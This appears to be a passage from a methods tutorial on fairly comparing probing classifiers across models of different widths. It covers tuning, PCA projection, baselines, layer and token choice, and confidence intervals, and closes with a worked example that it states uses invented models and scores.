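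One kind of probe that performs poorly can change which model ranks higher. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used several kinds of probe to predict language learners' proficiency from the activations of Qwen models. On average across all layers and probes, the 4-billion-weight model appeared to beat the 8-billion-weight model. This seemed to be because linear regression did unusually badly. Without it, the larger model was ahead by 0.002, effectively a tie.

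Using the same probe recipe on different models still means training a separate probe for each one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe trained on one will run on the other, but activation number 17 in one model has no particular connection with activation number 17 in the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes moved between the two models had an average AUROC of 48.0 on trivia questions, where 50 is chance. Probes used on the model they were trained on reached 96.6.

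The transferred probes reached 94.0 when they were given each input's relation to 300 shared anchor inputs instead of its raw activations. This gives both models the same width and coordinates, but the scores depend on the anchors as well as on the model. For most comparisons, training a new probe on each model is simpler.

### Tuning for each model

Researchers can also choose the probe's settings separately for each model. *MoMaTune* (2026) selects the penalty on validation data, refits the probe on the training and validation data together, and scores it once on the test data. Tuning can compensate for a difference in scale, because the probe for a model with smaller activations can use a weaker penalty. Ledneva and colleagues' DNA models swapped ranks when only the penalty varied, so tuning is worth the extra computation.

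Tuning can also make the comparison unfair, because trying more settings for one model gives a better chance of finding a good one. Suppose the true quality of the settings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 5 random settings is then, on average, 1.2 points above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.2 points above it. A researcher who tried 5 settings for the old model and 50 for the new one would give the new model an advantage of about one point.

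Even when two models get the same number of tuning attempts, the settings tried may suit one model better than the other. For example, a grid of penalties from 0.01 to 1 may contain the best value for one model but miss it for a model with smaller activations. It helps to bring the models' activations to a similar scale before tuning, to use a wide grid, and to extend the grid if the best value found is at its edge.

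### Projection to a common width

If differences in width make probes hard to compare, we can reduce every model's representations to the same width. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the representations vary most. If we keep the first 256 directions for each model, for example, the linear probes all have the same number of weights.

Xiao, Takano and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal*, tested what this does to a ranking. They compared twelve ways of representing biosynthetic gene clusters, groups of neighbouring genes that together encode the production of a compound such as an antibiotic. Some are pretrained networks. Others are simple counts, such as how often each protein domain (a functional part of a protein) occurs in the cluster, or how often each run of three amino acids or six DNA letters does.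 The probes predicted 13 chemical properties of the compound, and the score is the average Spearman correlation between predicted and true values:

| Representation | Reads | Width | Linear, full width | Linear, 256 components | MLP, full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBGC | Domains | 256 | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.641 |
| BiGCARP | Domains | 256 | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.678 |
| Domain counts | Domains | 3,932 | 0.354 | 0.622 | 0.585 |
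| BGC-MAC | Amino acids | 1,280 | 0.466 | 0.533 | 0.604 |
| Amino-acid counts | Amino acids | 8,000 | 0.506 | 0.464 | 0.602 |
| Evo 2 7B | DNA | 4,096 | 0.442 | 0.418 | 0.392 |
| DNA counts | DNA | 2,080 | 0.153 | 0.380 | 0.385 |

(DeepBGC and BiGCARP already had 256 numbers, so their linear scores stay the same.)

Domain counts rose from eleventh of twelve to first. The Spearman correlation between the two linear rankings of all twelve, calculated from the published scores, is only 0.28. The lead over DeepBGC is not secure, because DeepBGC's score is uncertain by about 0.04, but the rise in the domain counts' score from 0.354 to 0.622 is far larger than that.

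The likely reason is overfitting. The database contains only about 3,000 gene clusters, so the probe had more domain counts as inputs than training examples. Xiao and colleagues used the same penalty for every representation, and it was probably too weak for a representation this wide. A stronger penalty might have helped as much as the projection did. They also standardised the components after the projection, which amounts to whitening when the components are uncorrelated, so the experiment changed the representation's scale as well as its width.

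Scale clearly mattered in another of Xiao and colleagues' tasks, picking out a cluster's compound from a pool of candidates. With amino-acid counts, the right compound ranked in the top ten only 10% of the time after projection, compared with 55% before. They did not standardise the components in this task. When they rescaled every projected vector to the same length, the confidence intervals again overlapped those of the original scores.

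PCA can also remove the property being probed, because it keeps the directions with the most variance, whether or not they are informative. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to recognise which of ten languages a word came from. In the middle layers of every Qwen3 model, probes on the principal components, which held 98% of the variance, were close to chance, while probes on the remaining 2% were at least 99% accurate. In the OPT and XGLM families, the principal components held the language information at every layer. Comparing Qwen3 with OPT after PCA could therefore suggest that Qwen3 had not retained this information, even though probes on its full activations were at least 96% accurate at every layer.

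*Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that a few unusually large activations account for most of the variance in the middle layers of some model families, but not of others. Multiplying the activations by a random matrix, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* does to compress them to 64 numbers, avoids selecting directions by variance and doesn't single out any for removal. However, very large activations may still dominate the result.

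There is no neutral width, either. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) projected the activations of Pythia language models onto different numbers of components and trained sentiment probes on them. When there were few labelled examples, models with longer pretraining did best with fewer components. Mislabelled training examples also lowered the best number. Probes that used the number selected on validation data matched or beat probes that used the full activations. This suggests tuning the width for each model. A small dataset also limits the width, since 128 training examples have at most 127 principal components with any variance.

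Some researchers widen the smaller input instead. *TriLens* (2026) detects hallucinations from three measurements per layer, while a rival method uses one. As a control, *TriLens* repeats a single measurement three times so that both probes have the same number of inputs. But the copies don't let a linear probe fit any new labellings, and with weight decay they only make the penalty three times weaker. Its other control, which uses PCA to reduce the three measurements to the size of one, is a better test of width.

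### A baseline for each model

We can measure how well each probe would do without using what its model has learned, instead of making the probes equal. An untrained copy of a model has the same width, depth and tokeniser, so the probe's score on that copy shows what it can achieve with those alone. A control task, scored by selectivity, shows how much the probe can memorise from each model. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) repeats its probes on seven language models with random labels and with random vectors in place of the activations.

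Selectivity still depends partly on how easily a probe can read word identity from each model, as it did with ELMo and GPT-2. But it can show when a task is a poor basis for comparing models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, selectivity was near zero when probes predicted a word's dictionary form and strongly positive when they predicted its inflection. Differences between models on the first task could therefore largely reflect memorisation.

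If two models read the same text, a baseline computed from the raw input, such as word counts, is the same for both, so subtracting it from their probe scores leaves the gap between them unchanged. The baseline shows whether a probe on either model does better than word counts alone, but it can't correct for a difference in the models' widths.

The gene-cluster models read different inputs, so each needs its own baseline, projected and probed in the same way as the model. Evo 2 7B scores higher than the DNA counts by 0.289 with a linear probe at full width, by 0.038 after projection, and by 0.007 with an MLP. BGC-MAC scores 0.040 lower than the amino-acid counts with a linear probe at full width and 0.069 higher after projection. With an MLP the two are practically equal. The other probes do not support what the full-width linear scores alone would suggest, that pretraining helps a great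 deal with DNA and does harm with amino acids.

### Codelength, curves and limits

Codelength is useful for comparing models of different widths, because the variational code grows only with the part of the width that the probe uses. The prior still has to suit the scale of both models' activations, and both codelengths have to be measured on the same labels.

Plotting scores against the amount of training data can show that which method does better depends on dataset size, which a score at a single size would hide. When Xiao and colleagues sorted gene clusters into six broad classes, BGC-MAC scored slightly higher than domain counts with all the data (0.948 against 0.929, with overlapping confidence intervals). But with 32 to 128 labels, domain counts scored as well as BGC-MAC did with about twice as many. The counts are therefore the better choice for a laboratory with few labelled clusters,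 at least for this task.

Curves over probe size, such as Pareto frontiers, need a size axis that means the same for both models. The number of weights does not. For 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe on 768 activations has 34,560 weights, leaving out the constants. A probe on 4,096 activations can stay within that number only if we cap its rank at some $r$, which takes

$$r\,(4{,}096 + 45) = 4{,}141\,r$$

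weights. The largest $r$ that fits is 8. Equal numbers of weights would therefore let the probe read up to 45 directions of the narrow model but only 8 directions of the wide one. Limiting the rank to 8 for both models is fairer if the question is how many directions hold the property. It still gives the wide model more directions to choose from.

Zaiem and colleagues proposed comparing speech models by the best score that any probe can reach under a limit. This removes the preference for one probe family, but the ranking may still depend on whether the limit applies to weights, rank, computation or labelled examples. The limit should suit the purpose of the comparison. For example, someone who wants to run a detector on a phone has good reason to limit computation but not rank. The search for the best probe should also be equally thorough for each model.

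### Which layer and which tokens

Even perfectly matched probes can give a misleading comparison if they read unsuitable parts of the models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on image and language models. They probed every layer and eight places inside each layer, such as the outputs of the attention and normalisation steps.

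Odonnat and colleagues probed nine language models on a set of 24 text classification tasks. Llama3-3B scored 58.9% and Qwen3-8B scored 57.6% at the end of the last layer, where many researchers probe. Qwen3-8B was ahead at the best place in each model, with 61.6% against 61.3%. The two tied at 61.1% after the second normalisation step at 60% of the depth. No other pair of models reversed its order, so the choice of where to probe had little effect on the whole ranking.

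The accuracies at the best places are optimistic, because Odonnat and colleagues picked those places by test accuracy. A deeper model also has more places to choose from. For image models, the best place was most often inside the feedforward step. The vectors there are generally wider than at the end of the layer, so the probe has more weights, which may explain some of the gain. Extra weights can't explain the gain for the language models, because their best place, after the second normalisation step, has the same width as the end of the layer. But normalisation changes the scale of the activations, which could affect a probe with a fixed penalty.

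Probing every model at the same relative depth can also favour some models over others. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes for whether an answer is correct, models in the GPT-2 family did best at the last layer, while larger models did best at 46% to 75% of their depth, so probing all of them at the last layer would favour GPT-2 and probing them at the middle would favour the larger models. It is usually better to select each model's layer on validation data, with the same number of candidate layers for every model, and to report the scores of all the candidates.

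Probes are also harder to compare when the models' tokenisers split words differently. One tokeniser might keep "unhappiness" as a single token, while another splits it into "un", "happi" and "ness". A probe for parts of speech then needs a rule for getting one vector from the second model's three. If the model processes text from left to right, the vector for "un" can't reflect the rest of the word, so using the first piece puts the second model at a disadvantage. The vector for the last piece can reflect the whole word in both models. Averaging the vectors also works, but it includes early pieces whose vectors reflect only part of the word. Whatever the rule, each word should count as one example, since otherwise the probe for the model that splits words more often gets more training data and a different mix of test examples.

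For whole texts, *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) averaged over all tokens after comparing this with four alternatives, including the first and last tokens. Odonnat and colleagues also averaged, but left out special tokens such as beginning-of-text and end-of-text markers, which not every model has.

### Seeds and examples

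Many papers measure uncertainty by the spread of scores over a few random seeds, which can greatly understate it. On the task of finding the right compound, the domain counts scored 0.624, with a standard deviation of 0.006 over three training seeds. Xiao and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.562 to 0.684 for the same score. Retraining the probe changed the score little, but a different sample of gene clusters could have changed it by ten times as much.

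For two models tested on the same examples, an interval for the difference between them needs only the counts that McNemar's test uses. Suppose that out of $n$ test examples, only the first model's probe gets $b$ right and only the second model's probe gets $c$ right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The formula covers only the choice of test examples. To include the choice of training examples, researchers have to draw several training sets, use the same sets for both models, and compare the scores set by set.

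### A worked comparison

This example uses two invented models, Small and Large, with invented scores. Small has 768 activations per layer and Large has 4,096. A researcher wants to know how well each model represents whether the subject of a sentence is plural. For each model, she tries 20 probe settings on each of ten evenly spaced layers, selects the best combination of layer and setting on validation data, and tests it once on 2,000 new sentences. She repeats everything on an untrained copy of each model.

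| Probe | Training sentences | Small | Large | Small, untrained | Large, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 84% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Linear | 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 74% | 75% |
| MLP | 1,000 | 83% | 81% | 69% | 70% |
| MLP | 10,000 | 89% | 93% | 76% | 78% |

With 10,000 training sentences, Small leads by 3 points under the linear probe and Large leads by 4 points under the MLP. The linear probe classified 180 test sentences correctly only with Small and 120 only with Large, which gives a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.7 points for Small's lead. The MLP classified 170 correctly only with Large and 90 only with Small, which gives an interval of 2.4 to 5.6 points for Large's lead. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test sentences.

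The linear result supports the claim that a linear probe trained on 10,000 labelled sentences recovers the subject's number more accurately from Small than from Large, but it doesn't show that Small contains more information about the number. Large's linear score rose by five points when the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 sentences, and it might rise further with more. Some of the gap could come from having too few examples to fit a probe to Large's 4,096 activations, so the researcher would need more data before concluding that Large encodes number nonlinearly.

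The MLP result supports the claim that an MLP trained on the same 10,000 sentences recovers the number more accurately from Large than from Small. Large must contain enough information for 93% accuracy on sentences like these, within sampling error. Small's 89% is only a lower limit, since a better probe might score higher. The untrained copy of Large scores 2 points higher than the untrained copy of Small, so up to half of Large's 4-point lead might come from its architecture and width rather than what it learned.

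If the researcher wants to build a detector and can get only 1,000 labels, she should use Small with a linear probe. If she can get 10,000 labels and is willing to use an MLP, she should use Large.
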